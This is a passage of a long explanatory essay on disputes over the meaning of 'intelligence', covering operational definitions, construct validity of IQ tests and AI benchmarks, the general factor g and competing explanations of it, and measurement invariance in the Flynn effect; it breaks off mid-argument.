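# Disputes over the meaning of "intelligence" and the rationalist technique of tabooing words

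## Words, concepts and measures

Psychologists and AI researchers use the word "intelligence" constantly but have never settled on a definition, so people who argue about who or what is intelligent often agree on the facts. Suppose Ines and Tom have both used the same computer program for a month. They agree that it proves theorems and writes working software, but retains nothing between conversations. If someone teaches it a new card game on Monday, someone has to teach it the game again on Tuesday. Ines calls the program intelligent because it solves hard problems. Tom doesn't, because to him an intelligent thing is one that learns from experience. They both expect the same behavior from the program. They could have the same argument about a strong chess player who can't form new memories because of an injury.

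Philosophers call this a verbal dispute, meaning one that arises from a disagreement about what a word means rather than about the facts. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers counts a dispute as verbal only if the disagreement about meaning accounts for all of it. If Ines and Tom also disagreed about whether the program could remember the card game, they would still disagree after settling what the word meant. Chalmers thinks some verbal disputes matter, because a lot can depend on what a word covers. When nothing depends on it, he regards the dispute as an obstacle to get past.

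LessWrong is an online forum whose members discuss how to reason better and, much of the time, artificial intelligence. The writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2009. The rationalist community that grew up around it tries to resolve disputes over the meaning of a word like "intelligence" by "tabooing" the word, which means that both sides must say what they mean without using it.

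Ines and Tom use the same word for different concepts. A concept is what a speaker has in mind in using a word, and it determines what the speaker applies the word to. The program is separate from both the word and the concepts, and its workings and abilities stay the same whatever anyone calls it. If Ines and Tom want to settle the matter with numbers, they will also need a measure, which is a procedure that yields a number, such as an IQ test or an AI benchmark (a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models).

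It is easy to switch from one of these to another without noticing. The psychologist Hans Eysenck tried to prevent this by splitting the word into three senses, in a definition reprinted in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). Intelligence A is the anatomy and physiology of the brain, Intelligence B is what a person does with it in real life, and Intelligence C is performance on mental tests. A good night's sleep before a test might well raise C, but it would be odd to conclude from the higher score that A had substantially changed.

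### From concept to measure

Operationalisation is the choice of a measure to stand for a concept. To measure intelligence, Ines would probably give the program a hard mathematics paper. Tom would teach it a new game every Monday and test it every Tuesday. The program would score near the top on Ines's test and at the bottom on Tom's, and each of them could fairly call their test an intelligence test.

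Sternberg, Kaufman and Grigorenko, in *Applied Intelligence*, separate operational definitions, which define a thing by how people measure it, from "real" definitions, which try to state what the thing is. The purest operational definition of intelligence is the psychologist Edwin Boring's from 1923, that intelligence is what intelligence tests test. Sternberg and Kaufman, in *Human abilities*, call this definition empty and circular, and note that some researchers still use it. Its one advantage is that an intelligence test cannot fail to measure intelligence so defined.

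Beaujean, Benson and colleagues (2018), in *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, describe how American schools came to identify children with a "specific learning disability". The federal definition of 1969 required a disorder in one or more "basic psychological processes" but gave schools no practical way to decide who had one. In 1976 the US Office of Education supplied a criterion, a "severe discrepancy" between a child's achievement and intellectual ability. Most states applied it by calculating the difference between an IQ score and a score on a standard achievement test. Children's access to special teaching thus depended on a measure that didn't assess the psychological processes in the definition. Since 2004 federal law has no longer required the comparison, though states may still use it.

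Psychologists would call what went wrong there a failure of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it was chosen to stand for. With a ruler, this is rarely in doubt. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes a 1955 paper in which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl held that the question comes up whenever someone reads a test as a measure of a quality that isn't "operationally defined". Intelligence is the standard example of such a quality.

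*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of benchmarks for language models, lists several ways psychologists developed to check whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. A test has content validity if its tasks cover every important part of the concept. Tom's test has only card games, so it leaves out other kinds of learning. A test has convergent validity if its scores track scores on other tests of the same thing, and discriminant validity if they don't closely track scores on tests of different things. Tom's test would lack discriminant validity if its best performers were simply the fastest readers of rulebooks.

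AI benchmarks do rather badly on these checks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies the last two to fifty-six benchmarks and finds that those with the same label rank models no more alike than those with different labels. If the labels meant what they seem to mean, two benchmarks for "reasoning" should agree more with each other than with a benchmark for knowledge. The scores may still be useful, since whatever makes a model good at one kind of task may make it good at the rest, a pattern that psychologists also find in people and summarise as a "general factor". But that is a poor reason to trust the labels. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, reviewers who examined 445 language-model benchmarks found that more than half used a contested definition of what they were meant to measure, or no definition, and that nearly half came with no argument or evidence from their designers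 that the test measured it.

### What an IQ score is

An IQ score is a rank within a reference population, written as a number that looks like a quantity. The publisher gives the test to a large sample of people and works out how performance varies among people of each age. When a new candidate takes the test, the examiner finds the candidate's place in that distribution and converts it to a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. (The standard deviation is the usual statistical measure of how widely scores spread around their mean.) If a performance lies *z* standard deviations above the average for the group, then

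IQ = 100 + 15*z*

with *z* negative for performances below the average. The scale follows the bell curve, so about two-thirds of people come out between 85 and 115.

The current edition of the best-known adult test, the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, has a reference sample of 2,020 people, according to Pearson's *WAIS-5 by the numbers* (2025). Pearson, the test's publisher, tested them in 2023 and 2024 and matched them to the census on five demographic variables. It also publishes a sample score report (2024) for an imaginary woman of seventy. Seven subtests count towards her IQ, each scored on a scale with a mean of 10. Her scores add up to 82, compared with 70 for seven average scores, and the norms convert that total to an IQ of 111. This is 11/15, or 0.73, of a standard deviation above the mean, and about 77 per cent of a bell curve lies below that point, so the report puts her at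 the 77th percentile. It also gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 106 to 116, because she might have scored differently on another day.

The same report shows how much a scaled score depends on the comparison group. On Block Design, where the candidate copies patterns with coloured blocks, the woman earns 31 points. Compared with people her own age, that gives a scaled score of 11, a little above average. Compared with people aged 20 to 34, the same 31 points give an 8, well below average. On Vocabulary, the same performance earns her a 15 against her own age group and a 16 against the younger one.

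Beaujean and colleagues conclude that IQ scores are "at best" ordinal. The scores put people in order, but the step from 65 to 80 need not be the same amount of ability as the step from 100 to 115. It also makes no sense to call a person with an IQ of 140 twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70. A score of 100 means that someone did as well as the average person in the norming group, which leaves open how much of the ability that person has. A standard deviation describes how spread out a group is, so it isn't a fixed amount of ability in the way that a kelvin is a fixed amount of temperature.

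A rank can still be useful. Edward Thorndike, one of the founders of educational testing, wrote in 1921 that a score's value depended on how well it predicted a person's performance on other intellectual tasks. He thought testers would be wise to claim only as much predictive power as they had shown.

### A century of definitions

In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked leading researchers what they took intelligence to be, and it printed the views of fourteen of them, by the count of the reference publisher EBSCO. In his reply, published in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, Thorndike defined intellect as the power to respond well, judged by truth or fact. Lewis Terman, who had produced the most popular American IQ test, chose the ability to carry on abstract thinking, and he warned his colleagues against defining intelligence solely as the ability to pass the tests on a given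 scale. Walter Dearborn defined it as the capacity to learn or to profit by experience, and Herbert Woodrow defined it as "the capacity to acquire capacity". V. A. C. Henmon's definition included knowledge already possessed.

These definitions are interchangeable for most purposes. Arguments tend to start over the cases where they give different results, such as a man who has read very widely but now learns slowly. He has a good deal of intelligence by Henmon's definition and rather little by Woodrow's. Thorndike had seen this difficulty, and wrote that people asked to sort human behaviour into intellect, character, skill and so on would agree in perhaps ninety per cent of cases, but might agree very seldom if they had to make the division absolute.

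Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the exercise in 1986 with twenty-four experts. Sternberg and Kaufman recount that the experts again named learning and adaptation to the environment, the main themes of 1921, and added metacognition, a person's awareness and control of their own thinking. They did not agree on a single definition. An American Psychological Association task force, Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues (1995), remarked in *Intelligence* that two dozen theorists had produced two dozen somewhat different definitions. Progress Focused's *Why a universal definition of intelligence is impossible* (2024) reports that Sternberg himself, in a 2024 article, likened the search for the right definition to the quest for the Holy Grail.

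The nearest thing to a common declaration appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* on 13 December 1994, during the uproar over *The Bell Curve*, a book on IQ and social class in America. Fifty-two professors, Eysenck and Meehl among them, signed a list of twenty-five conclusions that they regarded as mainstream. The first described intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning quickly, among other things. The second was that intelligence tests measure it well. (The statement is now notorious for a later item, on which genetic differences might help to explain gaps in average scores between racial groups, a view that mainstream science has since rejected.)

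Gottfredson (1997), the psychologist who drafted the statement, later published the figures behind its fifty-two signatures in *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*. The newspaper had given her two weeks. She sent out 131 invitations, allowed no revisions, and had 100 replies by the deadline, of which 48 were refusals. Most of those who refused did not object to the definition. Some disliked the format or feared for their funding, and eleven said they didn't know enough to judge. Only four rejected the concept of general intelligence itself. The statement is therefore decent evidence that many specialists could accept one broad description, but weaker evidence that they would have written the same one unprompted, and the experience of 1986 suggests that they wouldn't have.

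Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter were more hopeful. By 2007 they had collected some seventy definitions: eighteen from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies, thirty-five from psychologists and eighteen from AI researchers. Legg and Hutter concede that no definition is objectively the correct one, but they argue that many of the seventy express the same idea in different words. Drawing on the common features, they defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

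Their list can also be used to argue against them. Ines can cite the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who defined intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems, and Tom can cite Dearborn. Legg and Hutter would reply that learning is implicit in their formula, because an agent that can't learn won't do well in many environments. That is reasonable as a rule, but Ines and Tom are arguing about an exception, a program that does remarkably well without any lasting learning.

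Some researchers doubt that more work on the wording would help. In *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argue that calling behaviour intelligent partly describes it and partly expresses approval, so people with different values will keep disagreeing about what counts as intelligent. In a debate with Haier and Sternberg, *Can we define Intelligence?* (2016), James Flynn says that Arthur Jensen, who also signed the 1994 statement, rejected the concept altogether because there was no consensus on it and nobody could measure it directly. Flynn thinks Jensen was mistaken, arguing that researchers still need some measured concept to check whether IQ scores predict how children do at school.

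A more recent survey found broad agreement among researchers on three criteria of intelligence. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked 303 researchers which of ten possible criteria mattered to their own use of the term. The survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025. About 86 per cent chose generalisation, and 83 per cent each chose adaptability and reasoning, with little difference between fields. However, 29 per cent of the researchers called the language models of the day intelligent. For each of the three criteria, between 54 and 59 per cent thought the models lacked it.

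So some of that disagreement was probably about the models, and newer models may have changed some minds. Some of it may still have been about the meaning of "reasoning", which is hardly a clearer word than "intelligence". Another 86 people started the survey but didn't finish it, and many of them left right after the background questions, just before they had to say what they meant by intelligence. Højer and colleagues suspect that they found this hard to say, though people also abandon surveys because they are bored.

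## How a test score comes to stand for intelligence

When Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is what the tests test, he meant it as a starting point. The US Army had given intelligence tests to its recruits during the First World War, and its finding that the average American had a "mental age" of about fourteen caused some public alarm. In 1922 the journalist Walter Lippmann warned in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, published in *The New Republic*, that people easily mistake an intelligence test for something like a foot rule because its results are numbers. Boring's *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* appeared in the same magazine the following year. Boring called his definition narrow and wished psychologists had picked a more technical word, since "intelligence" ordinarily means much more. He wanted them to keep to the definition only until further observation let them extend it.

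Boring then went well beyond his own definition. He noted that people who take a test twice get much the same score, and that people who do well on one test tend to do well on another. He inferred from this that the tests share a "common factor", which he compared to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time. He compared special abilities such as arithmetic to machines that use this power. Some competent army surgeons had scored badly, and Boring explained that they had less power and had therefore taken longer to acquire their skill. By this point he was treating intelligence as something that people have more or less of and that causes their scores, rather than as the score itself. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the definition, because a score is the result of a performance and can't help to produce it.

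### Operationalism

The physicist Percy Bridgman gave the best-known statement of the idea behind Boring's definition four years later. In his work at Harvard, he reached pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him. Every existing gauge failed at those pressures, so he had a practical reason to wonder what a concept means where nobody can yet measure it. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) answered that a concept is "synonymous" with the set of operations by which people measure it. A surveyor measures the length of a house plot by laying a rod along it, while an astronomer has to use light to measure the distance to a star. Bridgman held that the two lengths are different concepts, which strictly ought to have different names.

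This view is called operationalism. If it is right, Ines and Tom have nothing to argue about, because her mathematics paper and his card games define different concepts. But then neither of them could ask whether the other's test was any good. In his dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, the psychologist Denny Borsboom concludes that under operationalism every IQ test is valid, but only for itself. The publisher of a new edition of an intelligence test couldn't claim that it measured intelligence better than the old one, only that it measured something else.

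Bridgman later backed away from the strong version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) quotes his admission in 1938 that the sentence about synonymy, taken out of context, was "obviously going too far", and at a symposium in 1953 he complained that he had created a Frankenstein. By then operationalism had a large following in psychology, thanks in part to Boring and especially to his student S. S. Stevens. Later psychologists settled for a milder version. They used an operational definition to fix, for the time being, what would count as evidence of hunger or intelligence in a particular experiment, without supposing that it captured the word's full meaning.

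### Where *g* comes from

Boring's common factor came from Charles Spearman, who had proposed around the turn of the century that a single general ability lies behind performance in every school subject, so that a pupil's mark in English is the sum of a general part, a part peculiar to English and some random noise. He was trying to explain what psychologists now call the positive manifold, the finding that scores on different mental tests all correlate positively. People with large vocabularies, for example, tend to be better than average at arithmetic and at copying patterns with blocks. The general factor, or *g*, is the single statistical dimension that summarises this pattern.

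Suppose several thousand people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, block patterns and memory for digits. A psychologist rescales the scores so that each test has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and finds that every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. People who score one standard deviation above the mean on vocabulary will then average half a standard deviation above the mean on each of the others.

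One way to summarise the table is principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from person to person. Bigger weights would always give a bigger variance, so the rule is that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. The four tests are all related to one another in the same way, so the best weights are equal, at ½ each. The plain sum of the four scores has a variance of

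4 × 1 + 12 × 0.5 = 10

because each test contributes its own variance of 1, and each of the six pairs contributes its correlation twice. Weights of ½ divide this by four, which leaves 2.5. Statisticians call that number the eigenvalue of the first principal component. The four tests have a total variance of 4 between them, so the first component takes 2.5/4, or 62.5 per cent. Three further components take 0.5 each.

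The share depends on the length of the battery as well as on the correlations. If *k* tests all correlate at *r*, the first component takes

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

of the variance. With correlations of 0.5, two tests give 75 per cent and twenty tests give 52.5. In real batteries, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), the general factor usually takes 40 to 50 per cent in human samples (the same study found 66 per cent in the scores of language models). The statistician Cosma Shalizi puts the typical human figure lower, at around a third, in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007).

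Shalizi's larger complaint is that people read too much into such figures. If a set of measurements all correlate positively with one another, there must, as a matter of algebra, be a general factor that correlates positively with each of them. This factor can look important even when the data are random. Shalizi had his computer generate a thousand random tables of positive correlations between five imaginary tests, and a single factor described 47 per cent of the variance on average. In one table the factor described 56 per cent, and dropping the one test that fitted it badly raised the share to 68 per cent. A test maker who dropped poorly fitting tests in this way would get a stronger *g* without learning anything about people. In his classes Shalizi extracts a leading factor from the price, weight, horsepower and other attributes of cars, and it amounts to the size of the car.

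The algebra doesn't guarantee the positive correlations themselves, though. Those are a discovery about people, and a theory of intelligence has to explain them.

### Three ways to get the same table

Spearman's explanation was a common cause. In the example with four tests, it comes to

score = 0.71*g* + 0.71*s*

where *s* is whatever is peculiar to the test, noise included, and 0.71 is the square root of a half. The weight on *g* is the test's loading. Two tests have nothing in common except *g*, so their correlation is the product of their loadings, 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.5. Half the variance of each test comes from *g*. (The first component took 62.5 per cent because a weighted sum of scores also contains some of what is peculiar to each test.) The total score would be a good guide to *g*, and would correlate with it at 0.89.

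This theory predicts that the tests shouldn't correlate at all among people with exactly the same *g*. Spearman's own data fit this prediction closely enough, but data from larger and more varied collections of tests did not. Tests of similar kinds, such as vocabulary and reading, still correlate after controlling for *g*. Spearman's successors therefore added narrower factors for verbal ability, spatial ability and so on, often in a hierarchy with *g* at the top.

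Godfrey Thomson showed in the 1910s that the correlations don't require a common cause. In a simple model, the mind has 1,000 small, independent elements, so a person who has plenty of one is no more likely to have plenty of another. Each test draws on 500 of them at random, and a person's score is the sum of those 500. Any two tests will share about 250 elements. Their correlation is the number of shared elements divided by the number each test uses, which is about 250/500, or 0.5. Random selection moves it by a couple of hundredths.

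The psychologist gets the same table, eigenvalue and loadings of 0.71, even though no single element accounts for the correlations. Only about 62 of the 1,000 elements affect all four tests, and with ten tests, about one would affect all of them. Shalizi built a variant with 2,766 independent abilities, and factor analysis again produced one general factor.

Thomson's elements stay as they are throughout. In a newer explanation, mutualism, abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because they help one another to develop. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) describe it in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, and van der Maas had proposed it with other colleagues in 2006. A child with a good memory picks up words quickly, and a child who knows many words finds it easier to remember what she reads. In a simple version, each ability ends up at

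the level it would have reached alone + *m* × (the sum of the other three abilities)

If the levels the four abilities would have reached alone are unrelated and equally variable, and *m* is about 0.16, the finished abilities correlate at 0.5, which produces the same table for a third time. Van der Maas and his co-authors add that mutualism accounts for some facts about child development, such as the fact that performance in early childhood is a poor guide to later intelligence. They also think it fits current explanations of the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over the generations.

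A bigger sample would not help the psychologist choose between these explanations, since it would only make the estimate of 0.5 more precise. The psychologist needs other kinds of evidence, such as experiments, studies of how children's abilities grow, or knowledge of the brain.

### Cause or index

What kind of thing *g* is depends on which of these mechanisms is at work. In Spearman's theory, *g* is a cause that exists whether or not anyone tests for it, just as a fever exists whether or not anyone has a thermometer. The psychologist can replace the vocabulary test with another test that depends on *g* and still measure the same thing, perhaps more or less precisely. Psychometricians call this a reflective model because the scores reflect the factor.

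If mutualism is right, *g* is an index that summarises test scores in the way that the Dow Jones Industrial Average summarises share prices. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom point out that the Dow Jones doesn't cause economic growth. Psychometricians call this a formative model. Replacing the vocabulary test would then change what the index summarises. No set of tests is correct in itself, so a psychologist would choose the ones that best predict success at school or work, or the ones that test what a society values. The three psychologists write that in an extended version of their model, the number of books a person owns might well count towards the index.

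This is why they defend Boring's slogan, which they say most psychology students learn to regard as silly. If no separate quantity underlies the scores, the slogan leaves nothing out. In that case they doubt that "measurement" is the right word, but anyone who insists on it has to accept that intelligence is whatever IQ tests measure. They would not expect to find a gene or a brain area for *g*, any more than doctors expect to find the part of the body where health is. But working memory and other particular abilities may well have a basis in the brain that researchers can find.

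The defence works only for someone who always uses "intelligence" to mean the index. A person who defines intelligence as what the tests test, but then says that Anna does well at everything because she is so intelligent, has switched concepts. Ned Block and Gerald Dworkin complained in 1974 that psychometricians wanted to do both.

### The case for a causal *g*

None of this refutes a causal *g*. Shalizi grants that his statistical points, by themselves, give no reason to doubt that *g* is real. They show that factor analysis is poor evidence for it, though he thinks findings from neuroscience and cognitive psychology do count against *g*. Scores on different mental tests could easily have turned out to be unrelated, and one common cause is the simplest explanation of why they aren't. Shalizi suggests that the tests correlate because their makers design them to. Defenders of *g* reply that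 some very able psychometricians spent their careers looking for uncorrelated mental abilities and failed to find them.

The defenders also point out that the choice of tests seems to matter little. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) reports that a wide range of sensible batteries give very similar estimates of *g*. This shows that *g* is not an accident of one publisher's selection, but it is weaker evidence for a single underlying cause, because the agreement follows from the correlations, whatever produced them. Suppose the psychologist adds a second battery of four tests, and all eight tests correlate at 0.5. The totals on the two batteries will then correlate at 0.8, and with twelve tests in each they would correlate at 0.92. These figures would be the same if Thomson's independent elements produced the correlations.

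Evidence from the brain could do more to show whether *g* has a single cause. The philosopher Gökhan Akbay reviews some of it in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, including a 2007 theory by Rex Jung and Richard Haier that traces differences in *g* to a network of fourteen brain areas, mostly in the parietal and frontal cortex, and the connections between them. In support of this theory, the subtests with the highest loadings on *g* are also the ones whose scores correlate most strongly with the amount of grey matter. Other results are harder to reconcile. Haier found in 1988 that high scorers' brains used less energy during a reasoning test, which might mean they were more efficient, but a later study found that on difficult tasks high scorers showed more activity in the networks the task required. People with the same IQ can also have brains that differ in size, cortical thickness and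 patterns of activity. So far, the evidence seems to fit many contributors to a total somewhat better than a single cause, though a network that serves many kinds of task is still a plausible common cause.

Even a causal *g* might not work inside anyone's head in the way Boring imagined. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that the usual statistical models treat *g* as a cause of differences between people. Such a model may explain why Anna scores higher than Ben without explaining what happened in Anna's mind when she answered a question. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that a variable that causes nothing within a person isn't a cause at all, and Borsboom defended the position in *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015).

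### What makes a test valid

The choice between a cause and an index also affects what it means to call a test valid. In the standard account, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Cronbach and Meehl tried to get away from operationalism without giving up contact with observation. They held that saying scientifically what a thing is means setting out the laws in which it occurs. A theory of intelligence would link it to other qualities and to observable things, such as school marks or how fast children learn to read. Cronbach and Meehl called this system of laws a nomological network. A psychologist validates a test by deriving predictions from the network and checking them against the scores.

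The concept may change along the way. In one of their examples, a psychologist builds an intelligence test out of seven subtests. Scores on vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and spotting similarities correlate with one another, but reaction time and two simple perceptual tests don't correlate with the rest. The psychologist concludes that intelligence is skill with words, and this seems right for a while, because low scorers also misread complicated directions and fall for bad arguments. But then a block-pattern test, with instructions given in mime, turns out to correlate with the first four subtests. Skill with words doesn't explain this result, so the psychologist has to reconsider what intelligence is.

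Cronbach and Meehl saw that this procedure can't begin until people roughly agree on the network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, a result that persuades one that a test measures aggressiveness may persuade the other that it doesn't. Likewise, more data about the program wouldn't help Ines and Tom until they had said which concept they wanted to test.

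Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, replaced the network with two conditions. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and if variations in it cause variations in the scores. Borsboom had argued in his dissertation that the older account confuses validity with validation, the work of finding out whether a test is valid. He objects to the network because scores can have all the right correlations even when the test measures nothing real. If the theory links intelligence to wide general knowledge and a low rate of crime, a test whose scores correlate with both has so far passed, whether or not intelligence exists. He also thinks that psychology has nothing precise enough to be called a network, and suggests "nomological sketchwork" instead.

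For Borsboom, a test is either valid or not, and how accurately it measures the attribute is a separate question, which he leaves to statisticians. Oddly, this makes an IQ test a valid, though very inaccurate, test of how well people slept, because a bad night's sleep lowers their scores. His conditions also give psychologists little to do while the existence of *g* is in doubt, whereas Cronbach and Meehl at least offer a programme of work. But Borsboom is surely right that "this test measures intelligence" and "there is no such thing as intelligence" can't both be true, if "measures" means what it means for temperature. This view is connected to the defence of Boring that he helped to write. If *g* is only an index, an IQ test fails his first condition, and little is left of the claim that it measures intelligence except Boring's slogan.

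### The charge of circularity

Every new science has to start with measures it can't yet justify. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of temperature. People first judged heat by touch, and they accepted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with what they felt. It then proved more consistent than touch, and physicists eventually worked out why mercury expands when heated. By then nobody would have checked a thermometer by hand. Cronbach and Meehl thought intelligence testing had developed in the same way. Alfred Binet's scale, the first successful intelligence test, was accepted because it agreed with teachers' opinions of their pupils. By 1955, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, a psychologist would trust the test and ask what was wrong with the teachers' judgement or the child's study habits.

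Akbay accepts the comparison as a description of how testing began, but argues that the later stages never came. He calls the result "degenerate bootstrapping", meaning that tests, definitions and theories kept adjusting to one another without an independent check. Lewis Terman adapted Binet's scale for Americans in 1916, using data from 905 children, and selected the questions so that the average child of each age would score 100. When he and Maud Merrill revised the test in 1937, they judged the new version by its agreement with the old one. They also dropped items that favoured one sex, and chose the difficulty of the rest so that scores would form a bell curve. Nobody could then cite the bell curve, or the equal averages of boys and girls, as a finding about intelligence. Terman and Merrill knew this about the curve, and compared their position to lifting oneself over a fence by one's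 bootstraps.

David Wechsler, whose tests eventually overtook Terman's, objected that agreement with an older test matters only to people who already trust that test. He also asked how school progress could validate a test meant to improve on schools' judgement. According to Akbay, Wechsler then relied on the same kinds of evidence for his own scales.

The reasoning isn't completely circular. Akbay himself cites a correlation of about 0.2 between IQ scores and performance at work, which is low, but work is not a school exam and the test makers did not design it. He also thinks brain research could avoid the circularity if researchers stop judging their findings by how well they match IQ. His criticism matters little to someone who uses the scores only as an index, since an index has to predict something useful but doesn't require a theory of what underlies it.

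The lack of an account of how intelligence produces right answers seriously weakens the claim that the tests have found a cause. A physicist can justify trusting a thermometer over a hand by explaining that heat makes mercury expand. Psychologists have no comparable explanation, so one who trusts a child's IQ score of 135 over the judgment of three teachers can mostly appeal only to the child's scores on other tests.

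## How confusing the score with the concept derails arguments

People cite test scores in arguments about intelligence whether or not anyone has worked out what the scores measure. These arguments can sound convincing because they use the word "intelligence" throughout, though it may mean a concept in one step and a score in the next. The switch is easier to notice when someone writes the argument out line by line.

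### When scores rise or fall

For thirty years the Dutch draft board gave nearly every young man in the country the same test, a set of puzzles in which the candidate works out the missing piece of a pattern. In 1987 James Flynn reported that men tested in 1982 had scored about 20 IQ points higher, on average, than men tested in 1952. It is tempting to argue as follows:

1. The average score rose by 20 points.
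2. The test measures intelligence.
3. So young Dutchmen became much more intelligent.

If that were right, the average recruit of 1952 would have had an IQ of 80 by the standards of 1982, and about 91 per cent of the younger men would have outscored him. Flynn didn't believe it, and concluded at the time that the tests did not measure real intelligence. He later softened this view and, according to Fuchs (2025) in *Measurement-invariant IQ trajectories*, came to see the gains as genuine improvements in skills that modern schooling rewards, such as abstract classification and reasoning about hypothetical cases.

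Flynn found gains in thirteen other countries too. *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample* (Dworak, Revelle and Condon, 2023) describes a meta-analysis of American and British data that put the average rise at 2.31 points per decade, or 2.93 without the older data. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* gives gains of three to four points per decade on tests of fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems) and two on tests of crystallised intelligence (using what one has learned). Publishers reset the average to 100 with each new edition, so a person can score several points lower just by taking a newer test, which matters wherever a law sets an IQ cut-off.

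The weak point in the Dutch argument is line 2. Suppose that the better reasoners got the better scores in 1952, and did so again in 1982. The test then worked in both years, but the conclusion also requires that a man of a given ability would have got the same score in either year. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. The usual model of a subtest is

expected score = *a* + *b* × ability

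where *a* is the score of someone whose ability is at the zero point of the scale, and *b* is the number of points that each extra unit of ability adds. The subtest is invariant if *a* and *b* are the same for both groups. (The strictest version also requires the same amount of random noise.) If the recruits of 1982 had already met similar puzzles in magazines, *a* would have gone up, and they would have scored higher without being any abler.

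Nobody can observe ability directly, so researchers check whether the gains on different subtests are consistent with a rise in the general factor. Suppose the factor rose by half a standard deviation. Scores on a subtest with a loading of 0.8 should then have risen by 0.4 of a standard deviation, and scores on one with a loading of 0.4 by 0.2. If the first rose by 0.9 and the second didn't rise at all, no change in the factor can account for both. But if practice happened to lift every subtest in exact proportion to its loading, this method couldn't distinguish the result from a rise in the factor.

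Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, ran this kind of check on five sets of scores. Three were Dutch and covered gains on the Wechsler adult test from 1967 to 1999, on an aptitude test from 1984 to 1995, and on a children's test from 1982 to 1993. The other two came from other researchers' published studies. Wicherts and his colleagues concluded that invariance between generations was "untenable". On some subtests they found a uniform bias, which corresponds to a change in *a*. People of equal ability but different generations got different scores, and the gap was the same at every level of ability.

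Norway's armed forces have used the same intelligence test since 1954, so changes in the test can't explain the trends in its scores. It has three parts: pattern puzzles, word similarities and mathematical reasoning. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, found that scores rose until 1993, mostly because of the pattern puzzles, then fell, mostly because of the words and the mathematics. Neither trend came from a change in the general factor. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* mentions some more mundane explanations for the fall, including reliance on digital tools for calculation and outdated vocabulary questions. It also warns that a failure of measurement invariance doesn't rule out a real decline in ability.

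Norway is one of several countries where scores have started to fall. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites a review that found reversals in seven European countries. A newspaper that concluded people are getting stupider would be making the Dutch argument in reverse, with the same weak middle premise. In France, average IQ appeared to drop by 3.8 points between 1999 and 2009. Fuchs reports that later researchers traced the drop to a failure of invariance, and that the trend was actually a gain.

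Even when a test passes the check, the result may not generalise. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* established invariance and found that scores on figural reasoning fell by about five points per decade. Fuchs also used an invariant test of reasoning with patterns, but found that scores rose by about four points per decade between 2001 and 2024 among 1,223 people in German-speaking countries. The samples and years differ, so both results may be correct, but neither is enough to conclude that Germans in general are becoming more or less intelligent. In America, Dworak and her colleagues studied 394,378 adults who took an online test between 2006 and 2018. Overall scores fell, as did scores on pattern puzzles and number series, while scores on rotating three-dimensional shapes rose. The kind of people who choose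 to take a test online may also have changed over those years.

Some researchers call the gains of the twentieth century "hollow" because they aren't gains in *g*. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, reject the label. They analysed the scores of 1,187 twins from Louisville, Kentucky, whom psychologists had tested between the ages of 7 and 15 over four decades. The general factor rose by about 3.1 IQ points per decade, but eight of the eleven subtests rose by more or less than their loadings predicted. Vocabulary fell short by the equivalent of 3.25 IQ points per decade, and a test of copying symbols at speed exceeded its prediction by the same amount. (The model fitted the data rather poorly, probably in part because it had only one factor, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

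Giangrande and his colleagues object to calling the gains "hollow" for two reasons. First, the label equates *g* with intelligence, when *g* may be only an index of it. Second, the harm from iodine deficiency or a brain injury doesn't follow the loadings on *g* either, and nobody calls that harm hollow. The second reason shows that the gains may well matter to the people who have them, but not that they are gains in intelligence, which still depends on the concept the speaker has in mind.

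### Broad definitions and narrow tests

"Mainstream Science on Intelligence," a statement signed by professors and published in the *Wall Street Journal* in 1994, counts planning as part of intelligence and says that intelligence tests measure intelligence well. But a standard test doesn't ask anyone to plan a move to another city, or check a month later whether the plan worked.

The psychologist Keith Stanovich has made this complaint about the field in general. Many definitions of intelligence mention adaptive decision making, he points out, while the questions on the accepted tests look nothing like the tasks that researchers use to study decisions. People who read the definition and then look at a score may reason like this:

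1. Intelligence includes making good decisions.
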